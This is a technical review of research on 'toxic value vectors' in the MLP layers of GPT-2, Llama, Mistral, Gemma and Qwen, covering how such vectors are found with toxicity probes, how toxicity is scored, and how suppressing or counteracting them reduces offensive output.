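# Toxic value vectors in transformer MLP layers and the effect of suppressing them

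## How an MLP layer promotes words, and how toxicity is scored

Toxic value vectors are fixed weight vectors inside a language model that make insults, slurs and obscenities more probable when the model adds them to its running state. They sit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. Research on them began in 2022, mostly with GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and has since moved on to the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Much of the interest comes from the hope that, if a few vectors carry the offensive vocabulary, an engineer could switch them off without changing the rest of the model. "Toxicity" here means offensive wording in generated text, not whether a model helps with dangerous requests.

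To judge whether that hope is justified, we need to understand arithmetically how a single vector can make a word more likely, and know something about the automatic scorers that supply nearly all the evidence.

### The MLP layer as a sum of vectors

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through its layers. Each attention layer and each MLP layer computes an output and adds it to the stream. The stream is 1,024 numbers wide in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 MLP layers, and 4,096 numbers wide in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the output embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the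 sum of the exponentials.

A standard MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function f between them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treated the pair as a memory of keys and values. Each row of the first matrix is a key vector, k_i. Its dot product with the residual stream x, passed through f, gives a coefficient m_i. The coefficient scales a matching value vector v_i from the second matrix, and the layer's output is the sum of all the scaled value vectors:

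MLP(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n, where m_i = f(k_i · x)

A neuron consists of a key, its coefficient and its value vector. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, which gives 98,304 value vectors in total, and Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752. The keys and value vectors are weights, so only the coefficients change with the input.

Now take a token w with embedding e_w, its row in the output matrix. Its probability is exp(e_w · x) divided by a normalising sum over the whole vocabulary. Add one scaled value vector to the stream and the numerator becomes

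exp(e_w · (x + m_i v_i)) = exp(e_w · x) × exp(m_i e_w · v_i)

The neuron therefore multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(m_i e_w · v_i). The dot product e_w · v_i is a static score, computable from the weights without running the model. The coefficient m_i depends on the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying v_i by the output matrix gives the static scores of all tokens, and the tokens with the highest scores are those the vector promotes most. This multiplication is called the vocabulary projection, or logit lens.

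Suppose a toy model has two dimensions and two words. The value vector is v = (1, 0.5), the embedding of an insult is (2, 0) and that of a neutral word is (0, 1). The static scores are then 2 for the insult and 0.5 for the neutral word. With a coefficient of 1.5, the factors are exp(3), about 20, and exp(0.75), about 2.1, so the odds of the insult against the neutral word rise by a factor of exp(2.25), or about 9.5. If the insult starts at a probability of 1%, it ends near 9%. The neutral word drops from 99% to 91% despite its positive static score, because the normalising sum grows faster than its numerator. A positive score therefore guarantees a gain only relative to tokens with lower scores. With a coefficient of -0.1, the same vector slightly lowers the odds of the insult, multiplying them by exp(-0.15), or about 0.86.

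The derivation simplifies in two ways. It counts only the vector's direct effect on the output, although a vector added in layer 12 also changes what every later layer computes. It also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues checked the second simplification by projecting GPT-2's value vectors with and without normalisation. The two lists of top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with near zero for random vectors. The projection is therefore a fair but inexact guide to the words a vector promotes.

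In the same work, graduate students in language processing examined the top 30 tokens of ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer in the smallest GPT-2, looking for patterns shared by at least four tokens. They could assign 37% of the tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors of similar size. The students found the task hard, which probably lowered the count. Even so, many of a typical value vector's top tokens fit no theme, so a vector whose list is full of swearwords is unusually clear.

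Geva and colleagues also asked whether words reach the top of the model's ranking because value vectors push them up or because value vectors push other words down. They scored words against the ten largest value-vector contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a word rose to first place, the highest of its ten scores averaged 8.5. Words that lost first place received scores averaging close to zero, so the vectors mostly did not push them down. Promotion seems to be the main mechanism until the last two layers, where strong negative scores appear.

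### Positive and negative coefficients

The older activation function ReLU returns zero for every negative input, so a neuron built on it either adds its value vector or adds nothing. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Llama and Mistral use SiLU, which multiplies z by a logistic curve running from 0 to 1. When z is negative, both functions multiply it by a small positive fraction, so the result is slightly negative. The minimum is about -0.17 for GELU and about -0.28 for SiLU, and both functions return towards zero as z falls further. This helps in training because a neuron with a small negative output still receives a learning signal, while a ReLU neuron at zero receives none. In the toy case, a dot product of about 1.6 between key and stream gives GPT-2's neuron its coefficient of 1.5, and a dot product of -0.25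 gives the coefficient of -0.1.

Neuron coefficients in GPT-2 Medium are usually small and negative. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that 87% of the model's neurons had negative coefficients, compared with almost exactly 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

A negative coefficient reverses the ranking that a value vector gives to the vocabulary, so a vector that looks harmless in the usual projection can still promote obscenities. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of Alibaba's small models. Duan and colleagues compared value vectors with a toxicity probe, a linear classifier whose weights serve as a toxic direction, and picked some that point away from it, called anti-toxic value vectors. One of these, in layer 20, promotes fragments such as "ographic" and "adjacent"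 when its coefficient is positive. When the coefficient is negative, its top tokens are almost all swearwords, so the vector adds to toxicity. Toxic value vectors also switch, promoting ordinary tokens when their coefficients are negative. Duan and colleagues conclude that sorting vectors into toxic and non-toxic is misleading unless one also knows the coefficients, which follows from the sign reversal.

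A neuron with a small negative coefficient has little effect alone, but the effects of many such neurons multiply. A neuron with the reversed toy vector, (-1, -0.5), and a coefficient of -0.1 raises the odds of the insult by a factor of only 1.16. Fifteen such neurons raise them by a factor of 9.5, the same as the one toxic neuron with its coefficient of 1.5. Real layers do spread their output over many neurons. Geva and colleagues measure each neuron's contribution by multiplying the size of its coefficient by the length of its value vector, and the ten largest contributions in a GPT-2 layer typically make up only about 5% of the total. These ten can still dominate for a particular word, because the rest partly cancel, but a layer could still produce considerable toxicity that no single vector accounts for.

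Most models since GPT-2 form the coefficient differently. The MLP layers of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen are gated: they have a third weight matrix, and each neuron has a second input vector w_i besides its key. The coefficient becomes a product,

m_i = f(k_i · x) × (w_i · x)

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls the first factor the gate because it blocks the second when it is near zero. The output is still a sum of coefficients times value vectors, so the derivation above carries over unchanged. But the coefficients have a wider range, because the second factor can take either sign and any size. Suppose the gate's input is 3, which SiLU turns into 2.86, and the second factor is -1. The coefficient is then -2.86, far more negative than GELU alone could produce. In the toy case, it would cut the odds of the insult to about a seventieth,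 and an anti-toxic vector with the same coefficient would raise them about seventyfold.

Yang and colleagues attribute the negative coefficients in all four of their models to the smooth activation functions. That is surely right for GPT-2. In the gated models, the second factor looks like the better explanation, since it is negative about half the time and would, with almost any gate, produce the even split between positive and negative coefficients that they observed. The difference matters when applying results from one family to the other, because a GPT-2 neuron can push strongly in one direction and only weakly in the other, while a Llama neuron can push strongly in both.

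### The prompts and the scorers

To test whether changing value vectors makes a model less toxic, researchers need prompts that elicit toxic text. Nearly all of them use prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Gehman and colleagues collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. They then had five models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two variants of CTRL) continue the prompts. Their standard procedure was to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more.

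These are the challenge prompts, and later papers mostly use a version with 1,199 of them. Many are already offensive. Others are innocent but end where a swearword is likely to come next, such as after an opening quotation mark or the words "full of". Lee and colleagues show the prompt "Holy", for which GPT-2's most likely next word is an obscenity, with "cow" ranked a little lower. Starting scores on this set are a poor measure of how often a model swears in ordinary use, since the prompts were chosen because models failed on them.

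The scores in the early studies come from the Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It rates a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. This makes the scores good enough to detect large changes in an average over a thousand prompts, but rather weak for judging the response to any one prompt. Gehman and colleagues also warned that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity.

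They read the score as a probability of toxicity, citing Jigsaw's calibration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real body of text. A score of 0.7 therefore indicates neither how severe toxicity is nor how often it occurs, and the usual threshold of 0.5 is little more than a convention.

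A larger problem for research is that Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective, sometimes without telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published data to 11,676, although the text had not changed. They also rescored stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark then about six months old, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Two papers that both used Perspective may therefore have scored text with different versions of the model.

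Nobody will be able to repeat the measurements once Perspective shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing text snippets. These preserve a record of how the scorer behaved, but they can't be used to score new text from an edited model.

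Recent work on value vectors has mostly switched to Detoxify, an open classifier from the company Unitary. Researchers can download it and run a fixed version, which avoids the problem of silent updates if they state the version they used. Its idea of toxicity still depends on Jigsaw's, since Unitary trained it on three public datasets from Jigsaw competitions. Unitary warns in the documentation that Detoxify tends to rate profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". This bias does limited harm in a study of offensive vocabulary, but the classifier may miss a politely worded insult, and replacing a swearword with a milder one can look as if it removed the toxicity.

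This evaluation is also somewhat circular. Yang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues train their toxicity probes on a Jigsaw competition dataset, then score the results with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw labels. A direction learned from Jigsaw labels will therefore tend to do well when scored with Detoxify, and any blind spot in the labels will be present in both the probe and Detoxify.

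### Quality measures and comparisons between papers

A model could avoid toxicity by producing only full stops, so studies also check that an intervention leaves the language intact. They usually measure perplexity on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity of 21.7 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 22 equally likely tokens. A rise after an intervention signals damage. Yang and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, so their 3.08 for GPT-2 Medium is the same result as the 21.7 of Lee and colleagues.

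The second check, F1, measures how much the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real ones. Precision is the share of the model's tokens that occur in the real continuation, recall is the share of the real continuation's tokens that occur in the model's, and F1 is their harmonic mean. GPT-2 Medium scores 0.193 before any intervention. The score is low because a sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, so only changes in it are informative. Both checks use encyclopaedic prose, where swearing is rare, so an intervention could ruin a model's slang or fictional dialogue and still pass them.

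Toxicity figures from different papers are not directly comparable, as the starting values for unmodified models show.

| Study | Model | Scorer | Tokens generated | Measure | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | Perspective API | 20 | share of completions above 0.5 | 58.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | Perspective API | 20 | average score | 0.453 |
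| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Medium | Detoxify | 20 | average score | 0.545 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Detoxify | 20 | average score | 0.496 |
| Duan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Detoxify | 10 | average score | 0.427 |

The same change can affect the share above a threshold and the average score differently. If an intervention lowers every completion from 0.55 to 0.45, the average falls by 0.10 while the share above 0.5 falls from 100% to zero. The length of the scored text also affects the result. The two figures for Llama-3.1-8B come from the same scorer, but the lower one is from the study that scored only the first ten tokens, which gives the model fewer chances to swear. Other differences in set-up may also contribute to the gap.

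A reader also can't correct for the scorer by adding a constant. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report baseline toxicity scores for GPT-2 Medium that differ by 0.09. Each team then fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers likelier than rejected ones, and their scores were nearly identical afterward, at 0.208 and 0.210. Toxicity fell by 54% in one paper and by 61% in the other. The scorers may not explain the whole difference, since the fine-tuned models come from separate training runs, but the gap is large enough to justify comparing an intervention only with the baselines in its own paper.

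## Finding the value vectors that promote toxic words

Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary produces a list of the words it promotes, which someone must then read. In the annotation study by Geva and colleagues, a graduate student took an average of 8.5 minutes per vector. At that rate, one person would need about seven working years to read the lists for all 98,304 vectors in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers therefore rank the vectors automatically by their direction and read only the lists near the top. Other methods instead pick neurons by how strongly they respond to toxic text.

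### How much a token list proves

The annotation study is the main reason to take these lists seriously. Overall, 37% of the tokens promoted by real vectors fit a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The difference was proportionally larger for semantic patterns such as mammals, at 24.9% compared with 4%. One GPT-2 vector with a semantic pattern promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the overall figures were 55.1% for real vectors and 22.7% for random ones.

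The 16% for random vectors shows that even careful readers find patterns in noise. One rude word in a list is therefore weak evidence that a vector is related to toxicity, but a list made up almost entirely of obscenities is strong evidence.

Geva and colleagues also had the students read lists of tokens from the output of whole MLP layers. In these lists, 46% of tokens fit a pattern, but for 34.2% the pattern was just function words or punctuation. Only 11.8% fit other patterns, compared with 36.7% for single vectors, so single vectors are easier to interpret than the layer's total output. They may not be the best thing to edit, though, since the model only uses the total.

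### Ranking vectors with a toxicity probe

Lee and colleagues introduced the ranking that most later work uses. They ran 561,808 comments from a Jigsaw competition dataset, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, through GPT-2 Medium. For each comment they took the residual stream at the last layer and averaged it over all tokens, which gives one vector x̄ of 1,024 numbers. They then trained a linear classifier, the toxicity probe, on 90% of the comments. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, it is

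P(toxic) = σ(W · x̄ + b)

where σ is the logistic curve, b is a constant and W is a weight vector of the same width as the stream. W is the toxic direction: the further x̄ lies along it, the more confidently the probe calls the comment toxic.

The probe classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly, but most Jigsaw comments are harmless, so a rule that labels every comment non-toxic would also score well. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) trained the same kind of probe on a Jigsaw training set with 15,294 toxic and 144,277 non-toxic comments. That rule would be right 90.4% of the time on this set, and the probe reached 94.3%. The probes of Yang and colleagues reached 95.6% for GPT-2 Medium, 96.1% for Gemma-2-2B, 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 91.0% for Mistral-7B. If the larger collection has a similar balance, they beat the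 rule by about one to six points.

Projecting W itself onto the vocabulary gives better evidence. For GPT-2 and Mistral, nearly all of the top tokens are obscenities. For Llama, the first six are "en", "kommen", "F\*CK", "iyah", "f\*ck" and "dirty", so the direction mixes swearing with unrelated fragments. Nobody gave the probe a list of swearwords, so their appearance is a real finding. It also makes sense, because the model converts the last layer's residual stream into scores for the next token. The average of that stream over a toxic comment therefore contains the model's predictions of the rude words in the comment.

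The next step is to compare W with every value vector in the model by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(v, W) = (v · W) / (|v| |W|)

The cosine runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. In the toy model from earlier, with an insult at (2, 0) and a neutral word at (0, 1), a probe might have the weights (2, -1). The value vector (1, 0.5) then has a cosine of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 with the probe, and its reverse, (-1, -0.5), has a cosine of -0.6.

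Lee and colleagues kept the 128 vectors with the highest cosine, about 0.13% of the total, and report similar results with other cut-offs. A ranking would have a top 128 even if the model contained nothing toxic. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random vector has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so 98,304 random vectors would include 128 with a cosine above roughly 0.09. The tokens that the vectors promote are therefore needed as evidence, and near the top of the ranking they are toxic. Neuron 770 in layer 19 (counting from 0) promotes "sh\*t", "a\*\*", "cr\*p", "f\*ck", "garbage" and "trash". It is the standard example of a toxic value vector and also comes first in Yang and colleagues' ranking.

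Other vectors near the top are more specialised. Neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and neuron 1438 in layer 19 promotes sexual terms. Lee and colleagues suggest that each vector encodes a particular kind of toxicity or a context in which it appears in the training data. The lists support this, although the top tokens of neuron 255 also include "unacceptable", which can be used politely.

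### Splitting the toxic vectors into main directions

The 128 vectors overlap, so Lee and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the direction that captures the largest share of the vectors' combined squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction promotes general insults and obscenities. The second and third promote sexual words, and the third promotes mostly words for women and their bodies, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the dataset and the model.

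Yang and colleagues did the same with their own top 128 vectors from GPT-2 Medium and got slightly different groups: strong obscenities, then milder insults such as "stupid", "darn" and "idiots", then sexual terms. Both decompositions separate sexual terms from insults, so that distinction is probably real. The milder insults have their own direction in only one decomposition, and I would be wary of reading much into any single direction.

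Yang and colleagues considered sorting neurons by these three directions instead of by a single probe. They decided against it because 74.7% of value vectors point along at least one of the directions and against another, so a neuron could count as both toxic and anti-toxic. However, most value vectors have nothing to do with toxicity, so their signs on three perpendicular directions should be close to random, and three random signs are mixed 75% of the time. The 74.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the toxic vectors conflict with one another. It does suggest that the sign of a typical neuron's alignment carries almost no information. The same caution applies to a single probe, which puts roughly half of any random set of vectors on its toxic side.

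### Counting toxic neurons in newer models

Yang and colleagues applied the method to three newer models, using the top 256 vectors because these models are larger. They also defined a smaller, stricter set by projecting each vector onto the vocabulary and keeping it only if OpenAI's GPT-4o judged at least one of its top ten tokens toxic. Curse words, slurs and sexual content counted as toxic.

| Model | Value vectors | Vocabulary size | Neurons that pass the token test | Average toxicity on the challenge prompts |
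|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | about 50,000 | 59 | 0.545 |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | about 32,000 | 14 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | about 128,000 | 7 | 0.496 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 239,616 | about 256,000 | 3 | 0.488 |

Yang and colleagues don't say clearly whether GPT-4o judged every vector in each model or only the 256 closest to the probe. The second is more plausible, since they call the result a smaller subset and all their examples rank in the top 50. If so, the table counts only vectors that pass both tests, and it would leave out a vector that promotes an obscenity but ranks 300th by cosine similarity.

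GPT-2 Medium has about twenty times as many of these neurons as Gemma, yet its average toxicity is only slightly higher. Either the newer models produce most of their toxicity in other ways, or the test misses many of their toxic vectors, or both. A top-ten list is a much smaller fraction of Gemma's vocabulary than of GPT-2's, and a large vocabulary has more fragments and foreign words that can fill the ten places. Among the three newer models, the count falls as the vocabulary grows, but three models are too few to establish a cause.

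The test also lets in some doubtful cases. Of Gemma's three neurons, one promotes "idiot" and "moron" and another spellings of "sh\*t", but the tokens Yang and colleagues print for the third are "yes", "ridiculous", "absurd" and "ludicrous". It presumably passed because of a token further down its list. One of Mistral's 14 promotes "sexual", "girls", "women", "dating" and "porn", which share a topic but are not insults.

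### Anti-toxic value vectors

Yang and colleagues also examined the vectors at the bottom of the cosine ranking, which point most directly against the probe. They multiplied these vectors by -1 and projected the results to see which words each vector promotes when its coefficient is negative. Many of the resulting lists are as obscene as those of the toxic vectors. Duan and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

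| Model | Layer | Neuron | Coefficient | Examples of promoted tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 19 | 770 | positive | sh\*t, cr\*p, f\*ck, garbage | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 1882 | negative | maniac, thug, f\*cking | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 14065 | positive | sh\*t, cr\*p, rubbish, garbage | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 14671 | negative | f\*ck, f\*cked, sh\*t | Yang and colleagues |
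| Mistral-7B | 22 | 1061 | positive | f\*ck, sh\*t, bullsh\*t | Yang and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 14693 | negative | sh\*t, f\*ck, Block, p\*ss | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 6 | 1491 | positive | f\*cked, sh\*t, kinda, really | Duan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 22 | 2198 | negative | sh\*t, f\*ck, b\*tch, d\*ck | Duan and colleagues |

In Qwen3, the reversed lists are clearer. A toxic vector in layer 26 promotes "albums" and "peaked" alongside obscenities, while neuron 2198 in layer 22 promotes only obscenities when its sign is reversed. With a positive coefficient, it promotes "heed", "stable" and "categoryName". Other reversed vectors promote words that are only negative in tone, such as "harmful", "worse" and "unfavorable" for the fourth most anti-toxic vector in GPT-2 Medium.

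The counts of 59, 14, 7 and 3 leave out this side of the ranking. This matters less for GPT-2, whose coefficients are never strongly negative, than for the newer gated models.

For GPT-2 Medium, Duan and colleagues list several of the same vectors as Yang and colleagues, including neuron 770 in layer 19 and neuron 1882 in layer 10. All the teams print the same top tokens for their GPT-2 probe, so they may have shared one probe or its code, which would make the overlap weaker evidence of replication.

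### Neurons that rank high but seldom fire

Cosine similarity depends only on direction. Doubling the length of a value vector doubles its effect on the residual stream but leaves its cosine similarity unchanged. The formula also doesn't include the coefficient, so a vector can rank first yet have no effect because its neuron never fires.

Li and colleagues tested whether the value vectors closest to a toxicity probe actually promote toxic text in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters and 196,608 MLP neurons. For the 100 closest vectors, they measured each neuron's average coefficient while the model wrote 20 tokens after each of a set of English prompts chosen to draw toxic text. Only 36 of the 100 averages were above zero, and they treated only those 36 as actual sources of toxicity. Yang and colleagues found similarly that most of the top 100 toxic vectors in GPT-2 Medium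 have slightly negative average coefficients on the challenge prompts. This means that, on average, most of the vectors that look most toxic push very slightly away from toxicity.

An average can also hide a neuron that matters on only a few tokens. Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 5 on one token in a hundred and -0.1 on the rest. Its average is about -0.05, so Li and colleagues' filter would discard it, even though it may have caused the only obscenity in the text. A better filter would use the coefficient when the model is about to produce a toxic word.

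### Probes from different layers

Lee and colleagues trained their probe on the last layer but used it to rank vectors from all layers. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give a reason to doubt this method. They trained separate probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of probe weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Similarity was lowest in the early layers and higher towards the output. They conclude that the toxic direction rotates across layers and that no single direction describes it at every depth.

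Some of this rotation may come from training the probes. When thousands of dimensions carry overlapping information, two different weight vectors can classify equally well. Training two probes at the same layer on different halves of the data would show how much of the rotation is due to depth.

Even if the rotation is real, the last-layer probe is still useful for early vectors, because whatever an early MLP layer adds to the stream stays there unless later layers cancel it. A vector in layer 4 that points along the probe therefore pushes the output towards toxic words. Two of Gemma's three toxic neurons are in layers 3 and 4. The ranking is more likely to miss early vectors that work indirectly, by causing later layers to write something toxic. Such a vector need not resemble the last-layer probe, and its token list may look like nonsense. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues,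 2025) compared GPT-2's MLP outputs for toxic and non-toxic text layer by layer. In the first layers, the main difference projected to ordinary words such as "Painter" and "proper", and only the middle layers gave obscenities.

Atil and colleagues also found that their layer-11 probe spreads its weight over many dimensions of the residual stream, and they infer that changing a few neurons is unlikely to be enough. This inference is weak because a single value vector also has thousands of components, so one neuron can write to all of those dimensions at once. Testing whether a few neurons are enough requires experiments that change them.

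### Recognising toxic text and writing it

The probe learns to recognise toxicity from the model's internal states as the model reads human-written Jigsaw comments. The direction it finds may partly reflect the topics common in toxic comments, and a value vector could align with that part and score well without making the model swear. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) matches the task more closely by using the model's internal states while it writes its own replies to toxic prompts. It averages these states over up to 64 new tokens and excludes the prompt. However, an automatic classifier has to label the replies, so the classifier's mistakes carry over to the probes.

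Lee and colleagues trained their probes on the average over all tokens in a text, as did Yang and colleagues. Atil and colleagues found that probes trained on the last token consistently separated toxic from non-toxic text better than probes trained on that average.

### Hostility without swearwords

Token lists are best at revealing vectors whose effect shows in single words, such as swearwords, because "f\*ck" is offensive in almost any sentence. But a sentence that calls an ethnic group lazy may contain no offensive word. A vector that makes such sentences more likely could have ordinary adjectives as its top ten tokens, and nothing in that list would lead GPT-4o to mark the vector as toxic.

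Yang and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the usual toxic direction is largely a swearword direction. They built a substitute for the probe by averaging the embeddings of five swearwords and subtracting the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Using this substitute to guide changes to the neurons' coefficients gave results they describe as comparable to those with the trained probe.

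The probe also picks up some other kinds of hostility. Among the vectors that Li and colleagues found in mGPT, one promotes "propaganda", "corrupt", "conspiracy" and "fraud", with related words in other languages, and another promotes "accusations", "Satan" and "politician". *DAPI* (2025) trains a separate probe for each category of toxicity. At each step of generation, it uses the probe that best matches the model's current state, or none if they all point away from that state.

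More probes may not be enough to find value vectors for veiled prejudice. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports an attempt to find a toxic direction with ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. Removing one candidate direction made the output unintelligible. Removing another stopped the model from refusing outright, but it still did not write anything toxic. This is only weak evidence that no such direction exists, because the test required overcoming the model's refusals as well as finding toxicity. Still, nobody in this line of work has yet identified value vectors for veiled prejudice as clearly as Lee and colleagues identified neuron 770.

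## Counteracting toxicity by adding harmless vectors or subtracting toxic ones

The earliest experiments on toxic vocabulary in MLP layers left the toxic neurons in place and tried to counteract them. Geva and colleagues strengthened a few harmless value vectors in GPT-2 Medium, and Lee and colleagues subtracted a toxic vector from the residual stream. Both teams lowered toxicity considerably, but neither experiment shows which neurons had produced it.

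### Strengthening ten harmless vectors

Because value vectors work mainly by promoting words, Geva and colleagues reasoned that promoting polite words should make rude ones less likely. They searched the vectors' top 30 tokens for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten vectors with coherent lists, which took less than five minutes. One promotes "respectful", "honorable" and "decent", another "peaceful", "calm" and "trustworthy", and a third "should", "ought" and "wisely". All ten are in layers 14 to 23.

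They then fixed the ten coefficients at 3, whatever the input. For each neuron, this adds (3 - m_i) v_i to the residual stream, or roughly 3 v_i, since the usual coefficients are close to zero. The change pushes the model towards polite vocabulary by a nearly constant amount at every token.

In the toy model, the toxic neuron raised the insult's probability to about 9%. Suppose a harmless neuron has the value vector (0, 1), which gives the insult a static score of 0 and the neutral word a score of 1. With a coefficient of 3, this neuron divides the odds of the insult by exp(3), or about 20, which lowers the insult's probability to 0.5% even though the toxic neuron fires as before.

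Geva and colleagues also tried ten vectors they selected automatically and two existing methods that don't involve value vectors. The table gives the share of completions that scored above 0.5 on each of Perspective's six attributes.

| Attribute | Unmodified | Ten picked by hand | Ten graded automatically | Self-debiasing | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 58.5% | 30.8% | 52.7% | 37.2% | 46.9% |
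| Severe toxicity | 49.2% | 24.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 32.4% |
| Sexually explicit | 34.1% | 20.4% | 33.2% | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Threat | 16.4% | 6.0% | 13.3% | 7.8% | 16.3% |
| Profanity | 52.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% | 32.0% | 32.3% |
| Identity attack | 16.8% | 8.8% | 15.3% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 21.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 | 23.9 | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors nearly halved the share of toxic completions and did best on every attribute except identity attacks. They also raised perplexity the most, by 17%.

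### The word filter and self-debiasing

The word filter comes from Gehman and colleagues. It sets the score of any token that would complete a banned word to minus infinity, so the model can't produce the word. Perplexity is then useless as a measure, because a single banned word in the test text would make it infinite.

The filter shows how much of the measured toxicity depends on particular words. With the banned words removed, 46.9% of completions still counted as toxic and the share of threats barely changed, which makes sense because a threat like "I'm going to kill you" contains no swearword. The hand-picked vectors cut threats by 63%, so they must do more than displace obscenities. Perhaps they change the text's topic or tone.

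Self-debiasing uses the model's own knowledge of what toxic text looks like. As Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) describe it in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, the model predicts the next word twice. The first time it sees the ordinary prompt. The second time it sees the prompt after an introduction that encourages toxicity, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". If the introduction raises a word's probability, the method multiplies the word's ordinary probability by

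exp(λ × (p_ordinary - p_encouraged))

and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The constant λ sets the strength. Suppose a word has a probability of 5% after the ordinary prompt and 9% after the encouraging one. With λ = 50, the setting that Geva and colleagues used, the factor is exp(-2), or 0.14, and the word falls to about 0.7% before rescaling.

Self-debiasing can fail when the prompt is already so hostile that the introduction adds nothing. In one example from Schick and colleagues, the prompt quotes an abusive threat. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, continued it with the same repeated death threat both with and without self-debiasing at λ = 10. Fixed coefficients don't depend on comparing the model's predictions with and without an introduction, so they apply the vectors with the same strength after every prompt.

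Geva and colleagues conclude that their hand-picked vectors outperform self-debiasing, but this depends on how strongly each method is applied. In Schick and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, self-debiasing with λ = 50 cut toxic completions by 43% and raised perplexity by 10%. With λ = 100, it cut them by 52% and raised perplexity by 22%. The hand-picked vectors fall between these results, with a 47% cut and a 17% rise. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size, but it gives little reason to think that value vectors offer a better trade-off. They do need less computation, because self-debiasing requires an extra prediction for each attribute it suppresses.

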